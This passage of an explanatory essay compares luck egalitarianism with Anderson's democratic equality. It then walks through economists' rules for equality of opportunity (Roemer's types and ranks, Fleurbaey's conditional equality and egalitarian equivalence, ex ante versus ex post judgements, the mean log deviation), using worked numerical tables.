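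The reply is consistent with the definition, and it explains Brigid's complaint well. But a luck egalitarian who accepts it can no longer show that an inequality is fair just by showing that the worse-off person chose it. She also has to check that nobody else wrongly increased the disadvantage that came with that choice.

Thaysen and Albertsen's principle might let her keep the explanation within the theory. If Aodh had helped, the rescue would have cost only 1, so he seems responsible for creating the other 19. He should pay Brigid 19, and the three of them could share the remaining loss of 1. Brigid would then bear no more of the cost than Conor.

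This works well when Aodh's refusal was wrong. But suppose Aodh would have lost 60 by carrying out the rescue, and Brigid would have lost 70. Both might be free to refuse such a large sacrifice. If Brigid helps anyway, the same reasoning would make Aodh liable for 10 because he declined to do something he had no duty to do. To avoid this, the principle needs an account of how much people must give up for one another, which the distinction between choice and luck doesn't provide.

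Luck egalitarians can add such an account without giving up their central claim. They can still object to the gap between Ana and Carla, which Ana did not choose, and accept the gap between Dev and Carla, since Dev spent his money on himself and nobody failed in a duty to him. They can also still answer people who complain that equality makes the prudent pay for the reckless. Anyone who makes that complaint should object just as much to Brigid having to pay for Aodh.

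## Is justice about luck at all, or about how people treat one another?

Brigid can complain to Aodh that she ended up with less and that he left her to do his duty for him. She could still make the second complaint if a stranger later made up her loss. Relational egalitarians think equality is fundamentally about people standing as equals, and that the distribution of goods matters mainly because it affects how people relate to one another. Brouwer and Kloeg report that luck egalitarianism has lost some popularity to this view in recent years.

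Anderson gives the best-known statement of the view in the article that named luck egalitarianism. She argues that egalitarians should aim to end oppression, which people impose on one another, and to create a community of equals. In her view, it is neither just nor unjust that some people are born with less talent or worse health than others. Injustice arises from how people respond to such differences, for instance by excluding or dominating those who have less.

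Anderson appeals to the aims of egalitarian movements. Gay people have campaigned to appear in public without fear, and disabled people have campaigned for accessible buildings. Money to compensate them for bad luck would meet neither demand. But other movements have campaigned for higher wages and pensions, so this history doesn't show that distribution matters only because it affects social relations.

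The caste lottery shows how the two views differ. Vallentyne found it hard to condemn because every baby starts with the same prospects. A relational egalitarian can object simply because members of the lower castes have to defer to members of the higher ones. She would have the same objection if adults had gambled their way into the castes.

### What Anderson would guarantee

Anderson's own theory, democratic equality, guarantees law-abiding citizens lifelong access to whatever they need to escape oppression and function as equal citizens. She borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, which are what a person is actually able to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life.

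The guarantee covers basic human needs such as food, shelter and medical care. It also covers what people need to take part in the economy, including education and a free choice of occupation. As citizens, people need the vote, free speech, and the ability to use streets, shops and buses without others treating them as outcasts.

People don't need equal amounts of everything to stand as equals. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but an American can be an equal citizen even if she reads only English and can't interpret obscure literary theory. Some people will need more resources than others. A person who can't walk may need a wheelchair and an adapted van to get around as others do. If she would rather have the money for an expensive religious ritual, Anderson would still offer her the wheelchair instead, because citizens owe one another the means to take part in society but don't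 have to satisfy one another's preferences.

Adults who can work normally have to earn their income, provided they can find a job. But nobody can permanently lose the guarantee through a bad choice or sign it away. Anderson would void a contract that made someone a servant for life, even if the servant had agreed to it freely. She doesn't think this is paternalistic, because it rests on other people's duty not to enslave the servant rather than on a judgement about what is good for the servant.

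The reckless driver therefore gets treatment without anyone asking whether he deserves it. Anderson still holds people responsible by limiting which losses society compensates. A smoker with lung cancer is entitled to treatment, but not to compensation for her fear of dying or the pleasures she misses in hospital. The state may also tax cigarettes to pay for smokers' treatment.

### Letters from the State Equality Board

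Anderson thinks luck egalitarians insult the people they want to help. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends compensation cheques with letters explaining the reasons. The Board tells untalented people that others don't value what little they have to offer. It tells ugly and awkward people that it regrets that nobody wants to befriend or marry them, and suggests that they console themselves with the money.

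Anderson thinks keeping the reasons secret would not solve the problem, because people would still receive help on the ground that they are inferior. She contrasts pity with compassion. A compassionate person responds to suffering and has no further reason to act once it ends. A pitying person compares her own condition with someone else's and looks down on them. Luck egalitarians want to close gaps even when nobody is suffering, so Anderson concludes that their theory expresses pity.

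Arneson (1999) replies that this objection does not apply to the priority view, which gives us reasons to help people without comparing them with anyone else. That reply does not help luck egalitarians who think the comparison itself matters. They would do better to rewrite the letter so that it is not condescending. They could tell a low-paid worker that her wage depends on what buyers happen to want, and that better-paid people did nothing to deserve the difference.

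Tan (2008), in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, supports this kind of answer by applying the theory to institutions rather than nature. Eye colour is a matter of luck, but it raises no question of justice until institutions favour people with brown eyes. On this view, a low-paid worker's complaint is about how her society turns differences in talent into differences in income, so she doesn't have to say that anything is wrong with her.

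It is hard to offer people help with their looks without insulting them. If people shun someone because of a birth defect, Anderson thinks the injustice lies in the shunning, so she would prefer to change the attitudes behind it. But she admits that those attitudes may be too hard to change, and that providing plastic surgery may then be better. An official would have to decide whose appearance qualified, so her theory doesn't entirely avoid humiliating judgements.

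### Having to prove that nobody wants you

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff is more concerned with what people have to do to get help. Suppose jobs are plentiful and an unemployed man applies for a benefit that is only for people who can't find work. He has to show that he keeps failing at something most people find easy. In a passage that Brouwer and Kloeg quote, Wolff describes this as having to "make out a convincing case that one is a failure". During a recession, the man could point to the lack of jobs instead.

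In *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?*, Firth (2013) answers that people in an ideal egalitarian society would not feel ashamed to reveal a lack of talent, because they would think marketable talent is the wrong basis for judging anyone. This is a good defence of luck egalitarianism as an ideal, but it doesn't help a claimant whose neighbours do judge him by his job. The same worry would arise if a data-driven system, rather than an official, required claimants to reveal such facts.

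Eyal points out that most luck egalitarians would oppose compensation if the only way to provide it was humiliating enough. Withholding it would spare the man the interview but leave him poor. The government could avoid both problems by paying everyone a benefit without asking questions, although this would cost more and some of the money would go to people who had chosen not to work.

Anderson's theory also faces a version of this problem. She makes most people's income conditional on working if they are able to, so somebody has to decide who is able. The man who keeps losing jobs would still have to explain himself. Anderson also supports a qualified right to work for people who are willing and able, which would spare many of them the explanation, but not those who can't hold down any job.

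### Does choice carry so much weight?

Even if luck egalitarians could avoid insulting anyone, they might be wrong about why inequality matters. Scheffler (2005), in *Choice, circumstance, and the value of equality*, argues that egalitarians began to emphasise choice to answer conservative critics of the welfare state, and so took on the conservatives' difficulties in showing that people's choices can justify large inequalities. Scheffler thinks choice cannot justify them, and that trying to show otherwise leads egalitarians to moralise and to make doubtful claims about free will.

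Suppose two equally able sisters can each become a teacher or a banker. One chooses teaching and earns 40,000, and the other chooses banking and earns 200,000. The teacher chose her job, but she didn't choose how much each job pays. If bankers earned only 60,000, the same choice would have cost her far less. Anderson argues more generally that a free choice among options doesn't justify the options.

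A luck egalitarian might answer that the teacher knew both salaries and preferred to teach. She therefore has a weaker complaint than someone who could never have become a banker, but her choice doesn't show that a gap of 160,000 is fairer than one of 20,000.

*The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* quotes Scheffler's charge that the theory owes much of its appeal to "an implausible understanding of the metaphysical status of choice". Knight argues that outcomes should be equal if nobody is responsible. This addresses the worry about free will, but not Scheffler's claim that luck egalitarians misunderstand why people value equality.

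Tan replies that every plausible theory of distributive justice has to distinguish choice from luck at some point. Rawls, for example, uses the distinction to work out what equality requires. Scheffler can accept this, and agree that someone who wastes her opportunities has a weaker claim, but still deny that equality matters *because* luck is unfair. Tan himself traces Rawls's commitment to equality to an ideal of reciprocity between citizens, not to the unfairness of luck.

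### Can luck egalitarians include social standing?

Luck egalitarians could accept much of what Anderson says by counting social standing as one of the goods that people should have equally. Anderson acknowledges that Cohen's idea of advantage already includes freedom from exploitation. If people have to defer to others because of the family they were born into, they lack standing through no choice of their own, and a luck egalitarian can call this unfair. Brouwer and Kloeg note that philosophers still debate how far luck egalitarianism can include the relational view in this way.

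Treating standing like income has odd results, though. If two people swap places as master and servant every year, each has the same amount of standing over a lifetime, but they are never equals. And if a woman freely agrees to be a servant for life, a luck egalitarian who treats standing as just another good seems to have no objection, since the woman chose to have less of it. The luck egalitarian could make an exception and say that choice never justifies servitude, but would then need a reason like Anderson's.

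Arneson thinks relationships matter only because they affect the quality of people's lives. If perfectly equal relationships made everyone's life miserable, he would accept some inequality in them. Anderson worries that, under such theories, private happiness can make up for exclusion. She cites survey research in which disabled people were as happy as others, and argues that equal opportunity for welfare would give them no claim to accessible buildings. This is a good objection to Arneson's 1989 theory, which measured welfare by people's preferences. By 1999 he was measuring well-being by what is objectively worthwhile in life, so he could say that even a cheerful person loses something when others exclude her.

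Another way to reconcile the theories is to use them for different questions. Since Tan applies luck egalitarianism only once basic needs are met, a society might provide everything on Anderson's list first and let luck egalitarians divide the rest. But Anderson denies that the rest must be divided equally, even where inequalities don't result from people's choices, so the two theories would still disagree about it.

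Anderson and luck egalitarians may disagree less when nobody is asking for anything. If a man goes deaf and misses music, Anderson thinks others must not exclude him from conversation or public life, but she would not compensate him for the lost pleasure. A luck egalitarian can call his loss unfair and still agree that nobody owes him money for it.

### Setting the threshold

Since Anderson guarantees people *enough* and not equal amounts, her theory gives less guidance once everyone has enough. Arneson imagines a tax policy that pits people just above her threshold against people far above it. Suppose the threshold is an income of 25,000, and the government has to take 2,000 from people who earn either 30,000 or 300,000. Arneson thinks justice favours the poorer group, and that Anderson's theory gives no reason to prefer either. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight 2005) makes a similar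 objection about unchosen inequalities, including those between generations.

Anderson is somewhat less indifferent than this suggests. She accepts large differences in income only if the rich can't easily turn their money into political influence or higher status. She also thinks the contribution of low-paid workers is a reason to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest wages, since corporate executives, she says, could not make so many deals if they had to answer their own telephones. But if neither tax would affect anyone's standing or influence, it is hard to see how her theory could favour the poorer group as firmly as Arneson does.

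She could raise the threshold, but this would make the guarantee more expensive. Arneson points out that no amount of money can bring some people up to the threshold, and that helping others reach it may cost too much. An unconditional guarantee leaves little room to weigh these costs.

A high threshold also makes careful people pay more for other people's recklessness, just as a generous minimum would make Carla pay for Dev's retirement. If a man keeps injuring himself in motorcycle stunts, careful people pay each time, however often he has been warned. Anderson could propose taxing stunt riding, as she would tax cigarettes. This works for risks that the state can identify beforehand, but people can be reckless in ways that nobody has thought to tax.

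Arneson's own example is a rescue team that can save only one of three groups. Some schoolchildren are stranded in an unexpected blizzard, some experienced climbers knowingly chose a dangerous route, and some tourists ignored the rangers' warnings and got drunk on a steep slope. The risks to the team are the same for all three, and the park is about to close, so the decision won't influence future visitors. Arneson thinks the climbers and tourists have weaker claims because of their choices.

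The children also have more of their lives ahead of them, which Arneson counts as a separate reason to save them. The example would be a better test of responsibility if everyone were the same age. Even then, it seems fairer to save people who were caught by surprise than people who ignored a warning. But the team has to leave someone behind, whereas paramedics can usually treat Anderson's driver without abandoning anyone. So responsibility might be a reason to choose between equally urgent claims without cancelling any of them.

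Arneson allows for this by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. On his view, which he calls responsibility-catering prioritarianism, a benefit matters more if it is larger, if the recipient is worse off, and if she is less responsible for being badly off. The driver's recklessness weakens his claim, but his need may still outweigh that recklessness. Arneson admits that a full theory would have to include the weight of each factor.

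### Responsibility as a social practice

Emily McTernan proposes a middle position in *How to be a Responsibility-Sensitive Egalitarian*. She agrees with luck egalitarians that responsibility matters to justice, but thinks it matters because our social practices of holding one another responsible are valuable. She argues that the value of these practices explains the importance of fairness, choice and respect better than the wish to remove luck does.

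Suppose four flatmates take turns to cook, and one keeps skipping his turn. The others may reasonably stop cooking for him. They don't need to know whether he could have been a more considerate person, because the arrangement lets them rely on one another, and by holding him to it they treat him as someone who can keep an agreement. But if he misses a turn because he is ill, they should excuse him. They would be wrong to let him starve, whether he was ill or not.

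This approach has two advantages. It doesn't depend on solving the problem of free will, and it can limit the consequences of a choice to those that serve the purpose of the practice. McTernan thinks it should appeal even to relational egalitarians, who usually object to making equality depend on responsibility.

It is difficult to decide which practices are valuable. Many societies have blamed unmarried mothers for their poverty, and people who did so thought they were upholding responsibility. A relational egalitarian could reject that practice because it degrades the women. A luck egalitarian would add that the women's children are poor through no choice of their own. McTernan needs reasons like these to criticise a practice, so she can't rely on the fact that people already follow it.

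### A care assistant and an accountant

A pay gap shows where the theories disagree. Suppose an accountant earns 70,000, a care assistant in a nursing home earns less, and people in their society need 25,000 to live as equals. The table compares what Anderson's theory implies about this case with what follows from a luck egalitarianism that accepts the results of free choices.

| Care assistant's position | Luck egalitarianism | Democratic equality |
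|---|---|---|
| Earns 30,000 and lacks the talent for accountancy | Unfair | No objection to the gap in itself |
| Earns 30,000 and freely chose care work over accountancy | Fair | No objection to the gap in itself |
| Earns 18,000 and lacks the talent for accountancy | Unfair | Unjust |
| Earns 18,000 and freely chose care work over accountancy | Fair | Unjust |

When a nursing home worker is badly paid, luck egalitarians want to know why she has the job, while Anderson wants to know whether she can live as an equal while doing it. Anderson's argument starts from workers' dependence on one another. People who use the nursing home have in effect asked someone to do this work for them, so they can't justify paying her too little to live as their equal by telling her that she chose the job. Anderson takes this test from Cohen, who requires that a justification for a policy work when any member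 of society gives it to any other.

The two theories agree more often in practice than the table suggests. Both imply that accountancy firms act unjustly if they refuse to hire women, whatever the care assistant earns. Her situation can also be unjust under both theories if her school taught her too little mathematics to train as an accountant. Anderson thinks unequal investment in people's abilities explains much more of the difference in wages than inborn talent does, and a luck egalitarian would count a bad school as bad brute luck.

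On McTernan's approach, we would consider what the care assistant could reasonably expect when she took the job. If she accepted lower pay in return for shorter hours, there may be good reason to hold her to the bargain. But no valuable practice of responsibility seems to require that a full-time nursing home worker be unable to live as an equal.

More money may not be enough. Suppose the care assistant's manager can dismiss her at will and regularly humiliates her. A rise from 30,000 to 70,000 would close the pay gap, but she would still have to put up with him to keep her job. Anderson would want to change the manager's power over her. A luck egalitarian who counts standing as an advantage can agree, unless she could have taken an equally good job elsewhere and chose this one for the money.

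## How have economists turned the distinction into rules?

A government that agrees with luck egalitarians about the care assistant still has to decide how much money to transfer to her. She may be badly paid partly because of her schooling and partly because she preferred care work, and a tax office can't work out the amount just from knowing that her low pay is "partly unfair". Since the early 1990s, economists have developed rules for calculating it.

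Economists divide everything that affects a person's result into circumstances, for which society does not hold her responsible, and effort, for which it does. "Effort" so defined includes a taste for leisure or risk as well as hard work. The rules start from this division, so they do not settle whether effort is itself a matter of luck.

### Roemer's smokers

The economist John Roemer explained his method for general readers in a 1995 essay in Boston Review. He asks how much society should pay towards treating people who get lung cancer after years of smoking.

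Society first lists the circumstances that influence how much people smoke, which for Roemer are age, ethnicity, gender and occupation. It then sorts people who share the same circumstances into groups called types. One type might be 60-year-old white women who are college professors, and another 60-year-old Black men who are steelworkers.

Roemer then ranks the members of each type by how long they have smoked. In his hypothetical example, the median professor has smoked for 8 years and the median steelworker for 30. He considers the two equally responsible because each has smoked longer than half the people in their own type.

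Finally, society gives equal help to people at the same rank within their types. If it pays for all of the median professor's treatment, it must pay for all of the median steelworker's too. A professor and a steelworker who have each smoked longer than 80% of their type must also get equal help. Within a type, people who smoked less get more generous help.

Roemer uses rank because the range of behaviour in a type is a fact about the type, and nobody chose their type. If every steelworker had smoked for 30 years, he would conclude that not smoking was never a real option for them. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) supposes that effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. Someone with an effort of 1.25 would rank at the top of the disadvantaged type but above only a quarter of the advantaged type.

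The method works for income as well. In a more recent article, *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer compares Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, with Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Each earns more than 60% of the people in their own type. Roemer says they have made equal effort, even if Jack spent many more hours studying, as long as we can explain how Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study. Researchers have since applied the same measure to machine learning, for example in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018).

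### Choosing a policy

One policy can rarely equalise results at every rank. Roemer therefore takes the result of the type that does worst at each rank, averages these results over all the ranks, and picks the policy with the highest average.

Suppose there are two types of equal size and only two ranks, and a government has to choose one of three policies. The table shows the incomes each policy would produce.

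| Policy | Disadvantaged, low rank | Disadvantaged, high rank | Advantaged, low rank | Advantaged, high rank | Average income | Lowest income | Roemer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 22.5 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 14 | 22 | 18 | 34 | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| C | 15 | 16 | 16 | 30 | 19.25 | 15 | 15.5 |

Someone who wants the highest average income would choose A, and someone who cares only about the worst-off person would choose C. Roemer's rule selects B, where the lower of the two incomes is 14 at the low rank and 22 at the high rank, for an average of 18. The rule gives priority to the disadvantaged type at each rank, but it counts a gain of 1 equally whether it goes to the people who tried hardest or least.

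A government can apply this rule without observing anyone's effort. If more effort always brings a better result, and everyone in a type faces the same policy, the person with the 60th-centile income in her type must have made the 60th-centile effort. But this only follows if effort is the sole cause of differences within a type, which Roemer knows is false. He calls the assumption conservative because it attributes the effects of any circumstances missing from the list to effort.

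### Who makes the list?

Roemer leaves the list of circumstances to each society. He expects the United States to choose a shorter list than Sweden, and describes his proposal as political, not metaphysical. A government can therefore apply the method without settling the debate about free will. But a society with harsh views about poverty could also leave out parental income and announce that it had achieved equality of opportunity. A luck egalitarian would say that such a society was mistaken about responsibility, whatever its citizens believed.

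The list can also grow as people learn more. Roemer notes that some people may be biologically more prone to nicotine addiction. If doctors could measure this tendency, he would add it to the list, and some of what had looked like weak will would turn out to be circumstance.

In the more recent article, Roemer suggests that people are not responsible for anything they do before an "age of moral consent", which might be 16. Everything a girl has done by then, or that has happened to her, would count as a circumstance. If she stopped studying at 14 and earns little at 30, society should compensate her for the effects of that decision. He accepts that this has radical consequences for taxes on adults, and would rather spend the money earlier, so that nearly all children reach 16 with good skills.

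### Does rank measure responsibility?

Judging people by their rank within their group may excuse them for too much. Roemer attributes the whole 22-year gap in smoking between the median professor and the median steelworker to their circumstances. But some steelworkers may have known the risks as well as the professors did and decided, on reflection, that they cared more about enjoying the present.

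Roemer finds a similar objection in Dworkin's work. A child grows up in a poor home without books, comes to care little about education, and regards this attitude as part of who he is. As Roemer reads him, Dworkin would hold the child responsible for the low income that follows. Roemer would compensate the child, because a person's approval of his own tastes does not show that he had any control over them. Cohen would probably agree with Roemer, at least if the child would rather not be poor.

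Judging effort by rank may also excuse people for too little. A steelworker who is very prone to addiction may smoke longer than most of his type, and until someone measures that tendency, Roemer's method treats the difference as his responsibility. The method also counts bad brute luck as low effort. If a woman's employer goes bankrupt, she falls in the income ranking of her type, as though she had stopped trying. This is a serious flaw for a luck egalitarian, and Roemer says his method is "wanting" in this respect. The only remedy he suggests in the later article is to measure more circumstances.

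A person's rank also depends on what other people do. Suppose a health campaign persuades many steelworkers to quit early, so that a man who smoked for 30 years moves from the median of his type to the 80th centile. He would get less help, although his own smoking has not changed. Roemer could reply that the others' success shows that quitting was easier than it had seemed. That reply is fair if the campaign reached him too, but if it reached only other factories, he is being compared with people who had better options. Jenkins argues more generally in *Effort as Responsibility* that Roemer's comparisons, both within types and between them, fail to measure responsible action.

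Roemer thinks philosophers who invent such cases are holding social science to an impossible standard, because policymakers want to be approximately right about large groups and every model leaves something out. This is a good defence of using ranks to divide a budget between schools, where errors about individual pupils may largely cancel out, but a weaker defence of using them to set one man's hospital bill, because he bears the whole error.

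He makes better use of the point when he answers Anderson's objection that testing people's responsibility is intrusive. In his example, rich people get cancer while poor people get both cancer and tuberculosis, and a health ministry wants the two groups to live equally long. The ministry can study a small random sample of patients to learn how circumstances and habits affect the results of treatment. It can then spend more on tuberculosis and treat everyone who has the disease alike, without asking patients outside the sample about their income or habits. The drawback is that careless patients get the same care as careful ones.

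### How much more should effort bring?

Roemer's method determines who should end up equal but, as with Adam, Beatrice, Claude and Dorothy, not how much more the hard workers should have. In *Compensation and Responsibility*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) compare two answers using an example with four equal-sized groups. Each person has a social background worth 1 or 3 and an effort level of 1 or 3, and the government has 4 units of resources per person to distribute. A person's welfare is her background plus her resources, multiplied by her effort.

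The government could give 5 units to each person with a poor background and 3 to each person with a good one. Everyone would then have 6 to work with, and welfare would be 6 for people who make little effort and 18 for people who make a lot. It could instead shift resources towards the hard workers, so that welfare would be 27 for them and 3 for everyone else. Background makes no difference to welfare under either policy. Both therefore satisfy the *compensation principle*, which requires that people who make equal effort end up equally well off.

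The second policy has the higher average welfare, 15 instead of 12, because hard workers get more out of each unit. Someone who thinks inequalities due to effort don't matter might therefore prefer it. The first policy follows the *liberal reward principle*, which requires equal transfers to people in equal circumstances and so leaves differences due to effort in place. Its rationale is that if these differences are acceptable, the government has no reason to widen or narrow them. Fleurbaey and Maniquet find strong support for this principle in Rawls and Dworkin, and say that no philosopher in this debate seems to have explicitly defended giving people more because they use resources more productively.

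### Four people and two principles

The first policy satisfies both principles, but often no policy can. Suppose four people each earn their circumstance (1 or 3) multiplied by their effort (1 or 2), and the government can move money between them without changing what they earn.

| Person | Circumstance | Effort | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jonah | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kate | 3 | 1 | 3 |
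| Leo | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The compensation principle requires Iris and Kate to end up equal, since both made an effort of 1. Iris's transfer must therefore be 2 higher than Kate's. Jonah and Leo must also end up equal, so Jonah's transfer must be 4 higher than Leo's.

The liberal reward principle requires Iris and Jonah to receive the same transfer, because they share the same circumstances. Kate and Leo must also receive the same transfer as each other. The two types' transfers can then differ by only one amount, which can't be both 2 and 4.

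The conflict arises because Leo's circumstances make his effort worth more. An extra unit of effort brings Jonah 1 and Leo 3. If the effects of circumstance and effort were added instead, Iris, Jonah, Kate and Leo would earn 2, 3, 4 and 5, and circumstances would make a difference of 2 at either level of effort. The government could then take 1 each from Kate and Leo and give 1 each to Iris and Jonah. The four would end up with 3, 4, 3 and 4, which satisfies both principles.

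When the two are multiplied, someone can object to either principle. If the government follows liberal reward, Jonah can object that he worked as hard as Leo and gained a third as much from it, only because he was born in worse circumstances. If it compensates Jonah fully, Leo can object that he pays more than Kate, who had the same start, only because he worked harder.

Dworkin's envy test fails for the same reason if we extend it to people's circumstances as well as their money. Given how hard he works, Jonah would rather have Kate's circumstances and transfer than his own unless his transfer is at least 4 higher than hers. But given how little she works, Kate would rather have his circumstances and transfer if his transfer is more than 2 higher than hers. So whatever transfers the government chooses, at least one of them would prefer to swap.

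### Two compromises

Fleurbaey has proposed two rules that each satisfy one principle completely and the other in part. Under *conditional equality*, the government picks a reference level of effort and works out what each person would earn at that level. It then sets transfers that would make these imaginary incomes equal.

With a reference effort of 1, Iris and Jonah would each earn 1, while Kate and Leo would each earn 3. The average is 2, so the government takes 1 each from Kate and Leo and gives 1 each to Iris and Jonah. After these transfers are applied to their actual earnings, Iris has 2, Jonah 3, Kate 2 and Leo 5. People in equal circumstances receive equal transfers, as liberal reward requires. Iris and Kate end up equal, but Jonah still has 2 less than Leo.

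Under *egalitarian equivalence*, the government picks a reference circumstance instead. Each person receives what she would have earned in that circumstance with her actual effort, plus or minus an amount that is the same for everyone. With a reference circumstance of 1, Iris and Kate would earn 1 each and Jonah and Leo would earn 2 each, which makes 6 in total. The four actually earn 12, so the remaining 6 adds 1.5 to each share. Iris and Kate end up with 2.5 each, and Jonah and Leo with 3.5 each.

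This fully satisfies the compensation principle, but it satisfies liberal reward only for Iris and Jonah, who each receive 1.5. Kate pays 0.5 and Leo pays 2.5.

With a reference circumstance of 3, the four would earn 18 in total. That is 6 more than they have, so the rule subtracts 1.5 from each person's imaginary income. The table compares this rule with conditional equality at a reference effort of 2.

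| Rule | Iris | Jonah | Kate | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Conditional equality, reference effort 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference circumstance 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference circumstance 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The total is 12 in every row, and every rule uses the same information about each person's circumstances and effort. Yet depending on the rule, Leo receives between 3.5 and 5, and Iris between 1.5 and 3. Choosing between the rules is a moral decision, just like choosing what goes on the list of circumstances. A government could win agreement on the list and then settle much of what Leo and Iris receive through its choice of formula, which few voters would notice.

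There are some reasons to choose one reference over another. For example, conditional equality with a reference effort of 2 seems to overcompensate for Kate's initial advantage, since it leaves her with a third of what Iris has even though they worked equally hard.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet report a test for egalitarian equivalence, proposed by the economists Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, which requires that when one person works harder, nobody else's transfer falls. With a reference circumstance of 3, Iris's income falls from 2 to 1.5 when Jonah raises his effort from 1 to 2, because the rule rewards Jonah as if he had Leo's advantages and the others have to pay for it. With a reference circumstance of 1, her income is 2.5 either way, and if Leo works harder, the others gain. This is a good argument for using the worst circumstances as the reference, but doing so also means accepting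 the smallest reward for effort in the table.

### Weakening the reward principle

Another solution is to weaken the liberal reward requirement. *Les théories de l'égalité des opportunités de Fleurbaey et de Roemer*, an article on whether the two economists' theories can be reconciled, proposes a principle of "reward on average" that is compatible with full compensation. Fleurbaey and Maniquet discuss a weak condition that forbids transfers between groups of people with different levels of effort.

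Under this condition, Iris and Kate share their combined earnings of 4, and Jonah and Leo share their 8. Iris and Kate end up with 2 each, and Jonah and Leo with 4 each. Leo still pays more than Kate, but the hard workers as a group neither gain nor lose.

This result seems fair because each effort group contains one person from each type. But suppose both hard workers had a circumstance of 1 and both of the others had a circumstance of 3. The hard workers would earn 2 each and the others 3 each, and the condition would forbid any transfer between the two pairs. The hard workers would stay poorer only because of their circumstances. Egalitarian equivalence with a reference circumstance of 1 would instead give the hard workers 3 each and the others 2 each. Fleurbaey and Maniquet accept that the condition is unreasonable when circumstances and effort are related, which they often are.

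### Another look at gambles

The choice of rule can also reproduce the disagreement between Dworkin and Knight about gambles. In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, Fleurbaey (2007) thinks people should never be responsible for their luck, because even someone who loves gambling does not want to lose. He therefore counts luck as a circumstance, but whether the results of gambles are left as they are still depends on the rule.

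In his example, 40% of people inherit a fortune, say 100,000, and the rest inherit nothing. The government shares the inheritances equally, so everyone has 40,000. Half the population keeps the money safe and the other half invests it. Three quarters of the investors double their money, and the rest lose everything.

Conditional equality, with caution as the reference, requires no further transfers, because a cautious person would have 40,000 whatever her luck. By this measure everyone is already equal, including the investors who now have nothing. Egalitarian equivalence, with average luck as the reference, gives every investor 60,000, the average result of investing. The first outcome is close to Dworkin's position and the second to Knight's. So two people can agree that luck is a circumstance and still disagree about whether the ruined investors should get any help.

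### Before or after effort is known

The rules so far compare what people have after they have made their effort, which economists call an *ex post* judgement. A government can also make an *ex ante* judgement, which compares the prospects of each type before anyone knows how hard its members will work.

Suppose the government takes 1.5 each from Kate and Leo and gives 1.5 each to Iris and Jonah. Iris now has 2.5, Jonah 3.5, Kate 1.5 and Leo 4.5, so Iris and Jonah's type has an average income of 3, and so does Kate and Leo's. Anyone who judges a type's prospects by its average income would say the two types have equal opportunities. But Iris has 1 more than Kate for the same effort, and Jonah has 1 less than Leo for the same effort, so someone who judges results would object to both gaps.

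Incomes of 2, 4, 2 and 4 would satisfy both views in this case. But governments usually choose between imperfect policies, and then the two can conflict. In *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity* (2013), Fleurbaey and Peragine prove that no consistent ranking of policies can respect both. A simplified version of their proof uses four types of children, who grow up in the north or the south and with or without a tutor. The table shows their later incomes and how a reform would change some of them.

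| Type | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| North, no tutor | 30, rising to 31 | 40 |
| North, tutor | 34 | 44, falling to 43 |
| South, no tutor | 20 | 60, rising to 61 |
| South, tutor | 24, falling to 23 | 64 |

In each region, the children with a tutor have better prospects at every level of effort. The reform takes 1 from the tutored type and gives 1 to the untutored type in both the north and the south, so it makes two improvements if we judge it by prospects.

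The reform can also be judged by comparing the results of people who made the same effort. Among those who made little effort, it takes 1 from someone with 24 and gives it to someone with 30. Among those who made a lot, it takes 1 from someone with 44 and gives it to someone with 60. By this standard, the reform makes things worse in both groups.

Fleurbaey and Peragine think the clash between compensation and liberal reward is part of this wider conflict. Liberal reward compares people within a type, which fits the ex ante view, while compensation in its usual form compares people who made the same effort. They conclude that anyone who wants equal effort to bring equal success should give priority to results. They also find the ex ante principle misleading because it seems to express the same idea.

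This seems to fit what luck egalitarians believe. Kate is worse off than Iris through no fault of her own, and it doesn't help her that her type does as well as Iris's on average. But to judge prospects, a government only needs to know how incomes vary within each type, while to judge results it must also know, or assume, how hard each person tried. Many economists therefore use the ex ante view when they work with real data.

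That view also requires a moral choice about how much inequality between types should count against a society's average prosperity. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, express this choice as a single number, with higher values giving more weight to the types with the worst prospects. When they ranked American regions and generations, the order depended heavily on this number, and few comparisons stayed the same across even a small part of its possible range.

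## How much observed inequality comes from circumstances?

Economists can compare the average incomes of types, which are groups of people with the same circumstances, to estimate how much of a country's inequality circumstances predict. They call this amount inequality of opportunity.

The usual measure first replaces each person's income with the average for her type, which removes the differences within types and keeps the differences between them. It then divides the inequality that remains by the inequality in actual incomes.

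Iris, Jonah, Kate and Leo earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, for an average of 3. One common measure of inequality is the mean log deviation. For each person, divide the average income by her own income and take the natural logarithm, then average the results. If everyone earns the same, the answer is zero. For these four it is

(ln 3/1 + ln 3/2 + ln 3/3 + ln 3/6) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.203.

Iris and Jonah's type averages 1.5, and Kate and Leo's averages 4.5. If each person had her type's average, the mean log deviation would be

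(2 × ln 3/1.5 + 2 × ln 3/4.5) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.144.

Circumstances therefore account for 0.144 ÷ 0.203, or about 71% of the inequality.

Now suppose the survey didn't ask about the circumstance that separates the two types. All four people would belong to a single type with an average of 3, and the figure would fall to zero, although nothing about their lives had changed.

The figure would also be zero after the transfers of 1.5 that equalise the two types' average incomes, even though people who made the same effort would still have different incomes.

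### Too few types or too many

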